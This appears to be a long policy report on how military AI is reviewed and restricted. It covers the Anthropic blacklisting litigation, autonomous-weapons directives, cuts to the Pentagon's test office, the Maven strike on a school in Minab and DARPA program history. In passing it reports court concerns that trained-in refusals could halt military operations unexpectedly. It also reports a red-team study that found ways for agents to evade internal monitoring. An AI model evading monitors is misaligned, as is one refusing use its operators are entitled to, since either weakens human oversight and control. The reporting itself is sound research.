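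The evidence of a security risk was thin. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. By the time of the ruling, the government's lawyers had largely dropped the claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model through a "backdoor." They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings people cannot fully inspect. Deployed models do not change on their own, and the Department tests each new version before using it.

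Lin also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, that the government should have heard the company before punishing it, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with it. Just Security had made a similar point about the public threats, noting that the law "is not a sanctions authority." Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his powers. Anthropic got a permanent injunction and an order canceling the Department's action, according to Techdirt's Cathy Gellis (Gellis and Masnick 2026, *supply chain risk*).

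The ruling did not restore Anthropic's limits. Lin wrote that the Department was free to choose its own AI vendor, so it could still refuse to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The judges in Washington had already signaled more sympathy for the Department. In April they refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the supply of AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black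 box" at the May hearing.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026, No. 26-1049). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, relied on three facts. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had stopped government users more than once, and the company and the Department had disagreed over whether their contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Together, these facts left officials unsure that Claude would work when they needed it. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down unexpectedly and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

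The majority read the law very broadly. It took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, with no need for a bad motive. It considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it," as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, fears that the government could now treat ordinary, openly negotiated license terms as threats. A software company that sold the Army 500 user accounts and locked out the 501st user would also be declining to allow a use.

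The law contains some protection against that. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must decide in writing that the step is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. One such measure would be for the Army to buy another account. But the majority thought courts owed the Department "more deference" on national security, so the strength of the protection depends on how much courts require the Secretary to explain.

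Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read the same words as a list of hostile acts and concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. Anthropic had deceived nobody, since its two limits were in the contract. In her view, the majority treated any supplier able and willing to enforce a restriction as a certain threat once the Department found the restriction unreasonable. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements supported the opposite reading.

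The majority also rejected the claims that had succeeded in California. It found that the Department had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to respond afterward. On the speech claim, it held that the Department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

### Can both courts be right?

The courts disagree partly because the two statutes differ, and a judge could consistently find that Anthropic was not an adversary but did pose a risk under the broader law. But the courts cannot both be right about motive, at least for the two designations, because Hegseth made them together and for the same stated reasons.

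The record fits a mixed explanation better than either ruling. Anthropic's refusal is enough to explain why the Department wanted Claude out of its systems, but not why Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from dealing with the company, or why he and Trump announced the punishment on social media before officials had written the security analysis. Anger at Anthropic's public criticism explains those steps much better. An early analysis in Lawfare took a similar view, that Claude raised "concerning vendor reliability issues" but the legality of the designation was doubtful.

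The majority's worry about unpredictable models is also too broad, because it applies to every frontier AI company. They all train their models to refuse some requests, and nobody can fully predict what any of these models will do. If that made a product a supply chain risk, the Department would have to exclude OpenAI's models as well. An any-lawful-use clause would not solve the problem, because signing a contract does not change how a company has trained its model. Testing might solve it, and the Department was already testing Claude.

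On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. On November 20, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

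### The next company to refuse

For now, a company that refuses an any-lawful-use clause can expect to lose more than the contract. Neither court questioned the Department's right to decline to buy the company's product. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Department may also bar its contractors from using the product in military work, even if the company has been open about its limits and means no harm. Unless a higher court overturns it, the California ruling protects the company's other customers, so a defense contractor could still use Claude for its payroll, and a civilian agency could use it too.

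Companies may be more cautious than the law requires. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. For a contractor with one military project and 20 civilian ones, dropping the products may be easier than proving that nobody used Claude on the military project. Before the first injunction, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

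A company could reduce this risk by settling its limits before the military depends on its model. The Department's strongest argument was that Claude was already part of its systems and might fail at a bad moment. That argument would be harder to make about a product it had never installed. The contract could also specify how the Department may test for trained refusals and what help the company will provide if they stop working together. Amodei repeatedly offered such help during the negotiations, but a contract term would have been more dependable than his emailed offers.

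Speaking publicly is a harder choice. Public criticism helped Anthropic in California by giving the company a First Amendment claim that a private refusal might not have, but it made no difference in Washington. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicizing disputes with the Department. If they are, the public will hear less about which military uses AI companies think are unsafe.

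A very capable model gives a company some protection. In April, a month after the designation, Anthropic was discussing its new Mythos model with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, had begun using it. Officials who urgently want a product may work around their own ban, but they don't have to accept the company's limits when they do.

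Anthropic refused to agree to two uses of Claude, but its refusal did not prohibit the military from those uses. Hegseth could turn to other suppliers, and OpenAI had a deal within hours. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but neither company made the same limits a condition of doing business. If all four suppliers had insisted on the limit on autonomous weapons, the Department would have had to accept it, use a weaker model or build its own.

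## Testing and reviewing AI before and during military use

Even when a contract permits every lawful use of a model, someone still has to test whether the model is good enough for those uses. Before a surgeon places a brain implant in the first volunteer, a review board, the Pentagon's human research official and usually the FDA must all approve. No group of reviewers has the same power over military AI. Pentagon officials can refuse an autonomous weapon, but most of what frontier AI companies sell does not count as a weapon under their rules. Other reviewers can test a model or criticize it in public, but often without seeing how the military uses it.

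### Who must approve an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. The directive does not ban any type of weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it classifies weapons by what the human operator does. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human help. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as certain guided missiles, attacks only targets that a person has selected. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The government deliberately keeps "appropriate" flexible, so an officer might satisfy the rule by deciding when and where to launch a drone that then chooses its own targets.

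Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches for rocket launchers inside a marked area and fires without human approval. Before formal development starts, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Testers must then show that it works against an enemy who is trying to fool it, that it stays within the intended time and area, and that it breaks off or requests operator input when it can't. If machine learning later changes how the drone operates, they must test it again. Before troops can use it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition.

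This review is strong in its formal design, because the officials can refuse, decide before the engineers have built much, and read classified plans. But they are less independent than a university's review board, because their own department wants the weapon. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had pressed Anthropic to drop its limit on autonomous warfare. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for an "urgent military need." A law passed in December 2025 requires the Department to report any waiver to Congress within 30 days. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the notice must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver.

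It is unclear whether these officials have ever rejected a weapon. In 2023 Breaking Defense examined an official statement that implied no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to need it, or the Department had waived it. Later that year the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress may know more, because it has since required yearly reports on the approval and deployment of such weapons.

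### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year. The deadline was September 3, but no new version appears to be public. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but also to test it rigorously. A new directive could give more weight to either instruction.

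Senator Ruben Gallego feared that the Department would cut testing short. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Department would prevent autonomous weapons and AI systems that recommend targets from causing friendly fire among American troops. He also worried that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, which might then close its bases to US forces.

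Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That is a good argument about failures that would kill American troops or lose a battle, but it is weaker for mistakes that kill foreign civilians, since the unit responsible may still have accomplished its mission.

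A Defense Department official overstated what the directive requires when telling the same outlet that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop." In Pentagon usage, a human "in the loop" selects the targets, and the directive has a separate category for weapons that select targets without a human.

### What remains of the 2020 AI principles

The five ethical principles for AI that Air Force reviewers ask researchers about date from 2020. They apply well beyond research and weapons, but they did not give any reviewer the power to reject a system for violating them. They have had force mainly where another rule cites them, such as the Department of Defense's 2023 directive.

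Trump and Hegseth have not repealed the principles, but they have put more emphasis on speed. Hegseth wrote in his January 2026 strategy that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Trump's June memorandum replaced a Biden-era one on national security AI and set out a different list of qualities: reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. These cover much of what the Pentagon meant by "reliable" and "governable." "Equitable," which concerned unintended bias, has no close equivalent, although Trump forbade agencies to build "ideological bias" into AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, called the memorandum's promises about civil liberties "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

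Congress may have given the principles a new use. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires a Pentagon team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, and the framework must cover "compliance with ethical principles," among other subjects. The team has until June 2027 to finish the framework and until January 2028 to assess the Department's major AI systems. By then, companies will probably have replaced the models now in use several times.

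The law counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the Department use it in a year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users. A program that helps 40 specialists choose bombing targets might not need the assessment that would be required for a chatbot that helps 5,000 clerks write emails.

### Fewer people to check the tests

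The Pentagon also has an independent office for testing weapons under realistic conditions, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 after a series of failures, including M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. Its director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress, and can reject a program's test plan. According to the watchdog group POGO, the office must also ensure that a weapon is tested for combat before mass production. The Pentagon can still buy a weapon after a bad report, but Congress also receives the report.

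In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. He wrote in a memo that an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the office less able to oversee testing. Employees had more programs to follow, sometimes in areas they did not know, and told GAO that this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented flaws.

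A letter to Hegseth from members of both chambers' armed services committees (U.S. Senate, 2026) gives the auditors' figures. Authorized civilian positions fell from 126 to 30 and programs under oversight fell from 265 to 173, so the number of programs per civilian position rose from about two to almost six. The office also lost a support contract, which cut off its staff's access to test data for about two months.

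AI would strain this office even if it had kept its staff. The start of mass production sets a natural deadline for testing a rifle, but the military can give a finished AI model to thousands of people in a day and replace it a month later. The $200 million agreements with frontier AI companies are probably too small to count as major programs, which the office must oversee. The director can add smaller programs, but the letter shows that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on one of the Pentagon's faster buying tracks. Staff told GAO that the armed services could use that track to avoid some tests.

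Outsiders have also found it harder to follow the office's work. By the end of July 2026 the Department had removed the links to the office's unclassified annual reports, calling this a way to strengthen "operational security posture." POGO found that the files were still on the website in mid-August and republished them.

The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testing during development, recommends checking for unexpected behavior and for "calibrated trust," meaning that people rely on a system only as much as its performance deserves. Checking for calibrated trust is a good test for software that recommends targets, because an officer who accepts every recommendation adds no judgment of their own.

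### Government testing before release

Another executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement under which the government could get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. The government's main tester of commercial models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The center's researchers judged Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

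The arrangement may be less voluntary in practice. That month, Commerce had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models for almost three weeks, which gave other companies a strong reason to cooperate. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result amounts to licensing.

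Whether or not it is a license, the arrangement is hard for outsiders to judge. As of early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). The public therefore cannot check which tests the government runs, what counts as a failure, or who makes the final decision. The FDA also keeps some company data confidential, but it publishes the rules device makers must satisfy.

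Even a demanding test at this stage would cover only part of the military risk. Testers can check whether a model helps people hack a power grid, but they would have little reason to check whether it notices that an intelligence record is ten years old. They also could not know which other records and software the military will later connect to the model.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

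The companies have recently given some outsiders much closer access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

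Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to that of examiners who work inside a bank. The comparison describes the access METR's staff have more accurately than their power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, while METR's staff can only write reports and use whatever influence they gain from working in the building. They can embarrass a company that releases a dangerous model, but they have no legal authority to stop the release.

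Reports can still lead companies to change their practices. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had already spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. It also reports that when the work began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a major stage of training. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. The timing suggests that the testing contributed to this change, though OpenAI might have made it anyway.

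It is unclear whether either company's arrangement covers military versions of its models. If Anthropic's arrangement covers Claude Gov, METR could test the model before delivery. But Anthropic's own employees could not see what the Department typed into the installed model, so an evaluator with the same access could not either. OpenAI runs a safety system alongside its military service, and an evaluator might learn more there if OpenAI and the Department agreed. Much of that work would require a security clearance.

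Evaluators would also have trouble getting a fault fixed once the military depended on a model. In his June memorandum, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they rely on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This keeps a supplier from cutting off troops' access during a battle, but it could also delay the repair of a serious flaw, because the supplier would need officials' approval first. An implant maker that found a dangerous fault could normally warn doctors and start a recall itself.

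### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The American military used Palantir's Maven system, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and choose targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One American strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

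The United States hit the school by mistake, but the reasons are known only from press reports. NOTUS writes that the military had labeled the girls' school as a military facility, reportedly because its data were out of date. Newsweek cites US officials who blamed old intelligence, too much reliance on AI and ignored warnings. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by November 26.

Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That may well be true. If an old record described the building as a barracks, Maven could have displayed the record correctly, and the mistake would have been made by whoever failed to update or check it. But software that works as intended can still contribute to a disaster if it lets people act on bad records faster than they can verify them.

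A thousand targets in 24 hours is about one every 90 seconds. That rate doesn't measure how long people considered each target, since many teams can work at once and planners may have prepared a target months earlier. Only the Pentagon's records could show how long anyone spent on the school.

Claude's role in the strike is not publicly known. Press reports say Maven was running Claude at the time, and NOTUS repeats a report that the model helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks on the first day. Trump had given the Department six months to phase out Anthropic's products, so using Claude would not have broken that order. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in Minab, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026). It is plausible that he did not know, because Anthropic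 could see little of how the Department used Claude.

### Which review could have intervened?

Directive 3000.09 probably gave nobody the authority to stop Maven. The directive covers weapons, and Maven recommends targets to people who decide whether to attack them. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that this should change and that the software connecting the steps from finding a target to striking it should count as a weapon system in its own right.

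Similarly, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would make the Pentagon revise the directive to cover AI that supports operational planning or recommends targets. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change." He said the many specialists on a traditional planning staff check one another's work, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its answer. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also favored oversight but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen the rules as the technology improved.

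The table shows how far each review could have reached at the start of the war.

| Review | In place on February 28? | Would it have covered Maven? | What it could have done about an outdated record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Probably not | Nothing, unless the Department counted Maven as a weapon |
| 2020 AI principles | Yes | Yes | Prompted questions about the data, without power to refuse |
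| Operational test office | Yes, with far fewer staff | Only if on its oversight list | Tested whether users notice old records, and reported the result |
| Assessment of major AI systems | No, due by January 2028 | Yes, if it had 500 users | Depends on a framework not due until 2027 |
| Government testing before release | No, the order came in June | Only the underlying model | Very little |
| Embedded evaluators | No, they started in the fall | Unclear | Very little |
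| Commanders' checks on each target | Yes | Yes | Canceled the strike |

Only the commanders reviewing the attack had the power to stop it, access to the relevant information, and a chance to act before it happened. The laws of war require attackers to take precautions, and a recent picture of the building might have shown that it was a school. If reports that warnings were ignored are correct, the commanders' check was in place but failed.

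An earlier test could have made the check more likely to work. Testers could have given Maven records of 200 buildings, including 20 whose use had since changed, and asked officers to approve targets at the pace of a real campaign. If the officers had approved most of the 20, the Department would have had a reason to slow approvals or make the software display the age of every record. The test office had the expertise to demand such a test, though it could not have forced commanders to act on the result.

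### Looking for a deployment that a test delayed

The public record contains no clear case of a test or review that delayed or changed a military AI deployment. The closest example is from fiscal 2024, before the cuts, when the test office approved 24 test strategies and master plans and rejected one, according to DOT&E's *Executive Summary*. The rejection would have required a program to rewrite its plan, but the summary does not link it to AI.

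In the other candidate cases, OpenAI limited a public release and later tightened its internal monitoring, but neither step changed a military deployment. The government removed one AI model, Anthropic's, from military systems, but did so because of a dispute over contract terms.

Testers may have prevented bad deployments without telling anyone. If an Air Force team found that a model invented coordinates and chose another, it would have no reason to announce this. Secrecy also hides failures of review, so the lack of public examples of prevented deployments is only weak evidence that testing has had no effect.

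The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would improve record-keeping. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would write the existing weapons review into law, require systems to record how they selected targets, and set up a repository for failures and near misses. If someone reported a near miss at a school, the report could lead to a fix before the next campaign. The draft also relies on the operational test office to make sure the weapons work, but in the same year the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

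## Stopping a program: legislatures, budgets, failed milestones and refusal to take part

Testers can report that a system is unsafe, but only someone who controls its money or can withhold the work it needs can end it. For DARPA's programs, this has usually been Congress or the agency's own managers, and more rarely the scientists and companies DARPA hoped to hire. Many programs end for reasons unrelated to harm, so it matters who ended a program and why.

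### How Congress ended Total Information Awareness

The best-documented case of Congress stopping a DARPA program involved surveillance, not brain research. After September 11, 2001, John Poindexter, a former national security adviser to President Reagan, and Brian Sharkey, an executive at a defense contractor, proposed a system that would search huge collections of records for signs of planned terrorism. In early 2002 DARPA set up an Information Awareness Office under Poindexter to build the system, called Total Information Awareness (TIA). The columnist William Safire warned that the government would combine records of Americans' purchases, prescriptions, emails and travel in one enormous database.

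Congress first imposed conditions on TIA through a spending law in early 2003, which gave DARPA 90 days to report on the program and barred it from deploying a working system without Congress's permission. In testimony that March, DARPA (2003) described TIA as "a series of experiments" and stressed that it was only a research project. DARPA had changed "Total" to "Terrorism" in the program's name by the time it delivered its *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) in May.

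Neither step satisfied the Senate. In July its version of the defense spending bill banned all research and development for TIA, and the White House asked senators to remove the ban. The Washington Times (2003) noted that no member of the Appropriations Committee would take responsibility for the wording. Later that month the public learned about FutureMAP, a small part of TIA, which was a futures market on terrorism and other political events. DARPA dropped FutureMAP within hours. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who had led the opposition, said the discovery gave him another reason to keep pushing to end the whole program.

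He succeeded in September. Section 8131 of the defense spending act for fiscal 2004 provided that no federal money "may be obligated for the Terrorism Information Awareness Program." The text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), closed some obvious loopholes. It covered the program under either of its names, "any successor program," and the individual components DARPA had developed, whichever federal agency paid for them. In a statement accompanying the bill, the House and Senate negotiators also ordered DARPA to close Poindexter's office immediately.

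But under an exception in section 8131, intelligence agencies could still receive money for counterterrorism "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" described in a classified annex. Shane Harris, a National Journal reporter interviewed in Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside the National Security Agency*, learned from documents that a research office at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA) had taken over the program's two most important pieces, renamed them and kept many of the same contractors.

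| Part of TIA or of Poindexter's office | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Information Awareness Office | Closed on the negotiators' orders |
| Prototype system that would tie the tools together | Moved to the office at the NSA and renamed Basketball |
| Genoa II, software for analysts | Moved to the same office and renamed Topsail |
| Two war-gaming projects, a warning system for biological events, and software for foreign speech and text | Allowed to continue at DARPA, because the negotiators did not count them as part of TIA |

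Congress clearly constrained DARPA, since the White House wanted the research to continue and without the ban it very probably would have. The ban had much less effect on the technology, which survived at an agency the public knew less about. Harris's account suggests that many people, perhaps including some who voted to end TIA, were wrong to think it had ended. It does not show that anyone broke the law, since Congress had expressly funded tools of this kind.

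The exception allowed agencies to use the tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. Few of the rules that have applied to DARPA's research also cover later use. It is hard to know whether the agencies obeyed this limit. Poindexter's deputy, Robert Popp, told Harris that nobody had used the tools for domestic surveillance while he and Poindexter were in charge, but that he could not speak for what the NSA did on its own.

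DARPA had run TIA in the open, which helps explain why Congress could stop it. Poindexter gave speeches about the program, and DARPA invited contractors to conferences to learn about it and pitch ideas. Once the work was secret, even Wyden could not get a public answer. At a Senate hearing in early 2006, he asked intelligence and law enforcement chiefs whether Poindexter's projects were continuing elsewhere. Two said they did not know. The third, General Michael Hayden, who had led the NSA when the projects moved there, said he would like to answer in closed session.

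DARPA cancelled another project, LifeLog, without Congress banning it. Its researchers wanted to record everything a person wrote, said, saw and heard, and to track the person's movements by satellite. Moreno attributes the cancellation to an outcry over civil liberties, which here too was possible only because DARPA had disclosed the project.

### What the scandal did to brain research

DARPA's brain research was exposed to the same anger, because critics were now reading the agency's budget. In the years before the scandal, DARPA had been open about wanting to enhance soldiers. Michael Goldblatt, who assembled many of the programs, predicted that soldiers with "no physical, physiological, or cognitive limitation" would be essential to winning wars. Officials presented the programs to Vice President Dick Cheney in the summer of 2001, and Defense One writes that Cheney relished them.

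Defense One reports that the TIA controversy drew unwanted attention to this work and that Alan Rudolph, the zoologist who had managed much of the early research on linking brains to machines, then "found himself on the way out." The magazine implies that Rudolph lost his job because of the scandal, but it does not identify who made the decision. Rudolph's main program began in 1997 and DARPA's managers usually stay about five years, so he may have been due to leave anyway. Geoffrey Ling took over the effort.

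The research also nearly lost funding. In September 2003, Democracy Now!'s *Senate Slashes DARPA's Budget* relayed a Wired report that the Senate had cut hundreds of millions of dollars from the agency. Aviation Week's *Brain machine interface jeopardized by Senate bill, DOD says* reports the Pentagon's warning that a proposed cut had put the Brain Machine Interface program in jeopardy. An agency defending its budget has a reason to exaggerate the damage from a cut, and the program's supporters may have wanted senators to think of paralyzed patients.

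The work continued whether or not the cut went through. Two months after the vote on TIA, Government Executive's *Defense research agency seeks to create supersoldiers* (2003) described brain-machine interfaces as a current program with $19 million over two years. It also reported a $20 million effort to keep soldiers awake for a week and a $40 million effort to build powered suits. By April 2004, DARPA's program slides, *Direct Brain Machine Interface* (2004), listed the brain research as Human Assisted Neural Devices.

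The public did lose sight of some of the research. DARPA had given the journalist Joel Garreau unusual access to its managers and scientists in 2002 and 2003. *Enhancing the Warriors* (Garreau, 2005) reports that by 2005 the agency had curtailed press access to much of the enhancement work. It was still funding research meant to let soldiers go without sleep, block out pain or stop their own bleeding by concentrating on the wound. The scandal may therefore have made brain research harder to oversee.

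### Did Congress forbid a "superperson"?

Ling's colleagues mentioned to him a congressional "directive" against building "a superperson," which would have limited enhancement itself. Such a warning would have been plausible when Ling arrived at DARPA, around the time of the scandal.

No written directive has been found. Section 8131 and the negotiators' explanation of it deal with surveillance and do not mention enhancement. A committee might have put such an instruction in one of the long reports that accompany spending bills. Agencies generally follow these reports even though they are not law. A member of Congress or an aide might also have given the instruction by phone or in a private meeting. Ling heard about it secondhand, so one senator's pointed question could have been retold as an order from Congress.

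DARPA's conduct is better evidence than what its officials remember. In fall 2003 Steven Wax, the acting head of the office that ran these programs, told Government Executive that DARPA preferred to think of them as "maintaining the type of capability that the soldier arrives with." On this view, a drug that keeps a soldier alert for seven days prevents a decline rather than improving the soldier. If Congress had objected only to the stated goal of building superior people, Wax's description would have met the objection without any change to the experiments.

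Any such limit also had no visible effect on later programs. In 2016, DARPA openly set out to make healthy people learn faster, and in 2018 it set out to give healthy troops a brain interface. Nobody can produce such a directive, and DARPA's public plans appear to contradict it, so it does not count as a constraint. At most, it made officials choose their words more carefully for some years.

Wax described a less formal check. He said that DARPA weighed ethical concerns when it chose projects and had recently invited a bioethicist to speak to its program managers, but he gave no example of a project that it had turned down. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns against government secrecy, suggested that Congress's defense committees ask whether DARPA was telling them enough and whether they had enough staff to examine its programs carefully.

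### Programs that ran out of money or did not work

Most DARPA projects end without pressure from critics. Government Executive cited an estimate that 85 percent of them fail, and a DARPA spokesperson defended the rate, arguing that nobody can be revolutionary by being conservative.

A typical example is RealNose, which DARPA began in 2007 to build an artificial dog's nose that could smell chemical weapons, using the same kind of receptor proteins that real noses contain. The proteins were too unstable at room temperature, and DARPA ended the program after three years, according to Scientific American's *Pentagon Gambles on Brain Implants, Bionic Limbs and Combat Exoskeletons*. A manager used the power to stop a program, but for a technical reason unrelated to dual-use risk.

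Work that stops for lack of money can resume with new funding, as it did with the memory implant. Ted Berger's team spent about six years testing the device in animals under the REMIND program. Then, Berger told Codon, "we ran out of money," and the team had none left for trials in people. It later tested the implant in patients with $1 million from Elon Musk and support from DARPA's next memory program, RAM.

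The research stopped at animals for a while because it lacked money, not because anyone at DARPA had decided that a memory implant was too dangerous to test on people. The result might have looked the same as if an ethics panel had ended the work there. But a lack of money stops research only until another funder appears. Musk's interest extended to healthy adults, so the new funding had a broader aim than the old.

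This kind of failure is easy to mistake for successful oversight. Soldiers use almost nothing that came out of DARPA's 40 or so neurotechnology programs, but that does not show that review boards and ethics panels kept dangerous devices off the battlefield. If the 85 percent estimate held for these programs, about 34 of the 40 would have failed even if nobody had ever raised an ethical objection, so one would expect an absence of brain-controlled weapons with or without good oversight.

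Biology probably explains more of it. Doug Weber, the former DARPA manager, told Defense One that electrodes in the brain stop working after a few months or years. They cause repeated bleeding, and the nearby cells become sick and much less active. An air force has little use for a pilot whose interface may need surgical replacement before the next deployment, so no committee had to forbid such implants.

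Technical failure can also end the wrong projects. Suppose DARPA funds a headset to help interrogators detect fear and an implant to treat depression. If the headset works but the implant's battery overheats, DARPA would keep the interrogation tool and drop the treatment, because its milestones measure whether a device works. If the headset failed because its sensors were too weak, another agency could revive it once someone built better ones. An ethical objection to the headset could still apply after the sensors improved.

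Outsiders cannot easily sort DARPA's failures by cause. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the agency could not determine how often its programs met their goals or how often it canceled contracts. When a project looks unfeasible, managers often change the definition of success and save what they can. DARPA also did not publish a list of its grants or analyze whether its managers were picking the best teams. The MIT economist Pierre Azoulay called this "a big problem." Alicia Jackson, then deputy director of the Biological Technologies Office, laughed at the suggestion that the office should be more introspective, because it had little money for overhead.

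A short public note on why each program ended would take little effort to write. Researchers could then stop counting programs that ended because proteins were unstable or money ran out as evidence of oversight.

### Neuroscientists who refuse

Some scientists have tried to stop military uses of brain research by refusing to work on them. The best-known attempt is a pledge promoted around 2010 by Curtis Bell, a neuroscientist at Oregon Health & Science University. Signers promised not to knowingly help apply neuroscience to violations of human rights or international law, particularly torture and aggressive war.

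Bell later told Scientific American that he worried someone could use precise brain stimulation to change a prisoner's personality. In the mid-twentieth century, doctors had subdued some troublesome prisoners by cutting connections in the front of their brains. With precise stimulation, Bell said, "You wouldn't need to damage all the frontal lobes." Someone could target one small structure instead.

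Only a small part of the field signed the pledge, and the pledge had no obvious effect on DARPA's ability to hire. The agency opened its biology office in April 2014 with an annual budget of $288 million. It had already put more than $50 million into a few brain programs while the National Institutes of Health was still writing its ten-year plan. Leading universities competed for the money, and many of their scientists reasoned that patients needed better prosthetics and psychiatric treatments regardless of who funded them.

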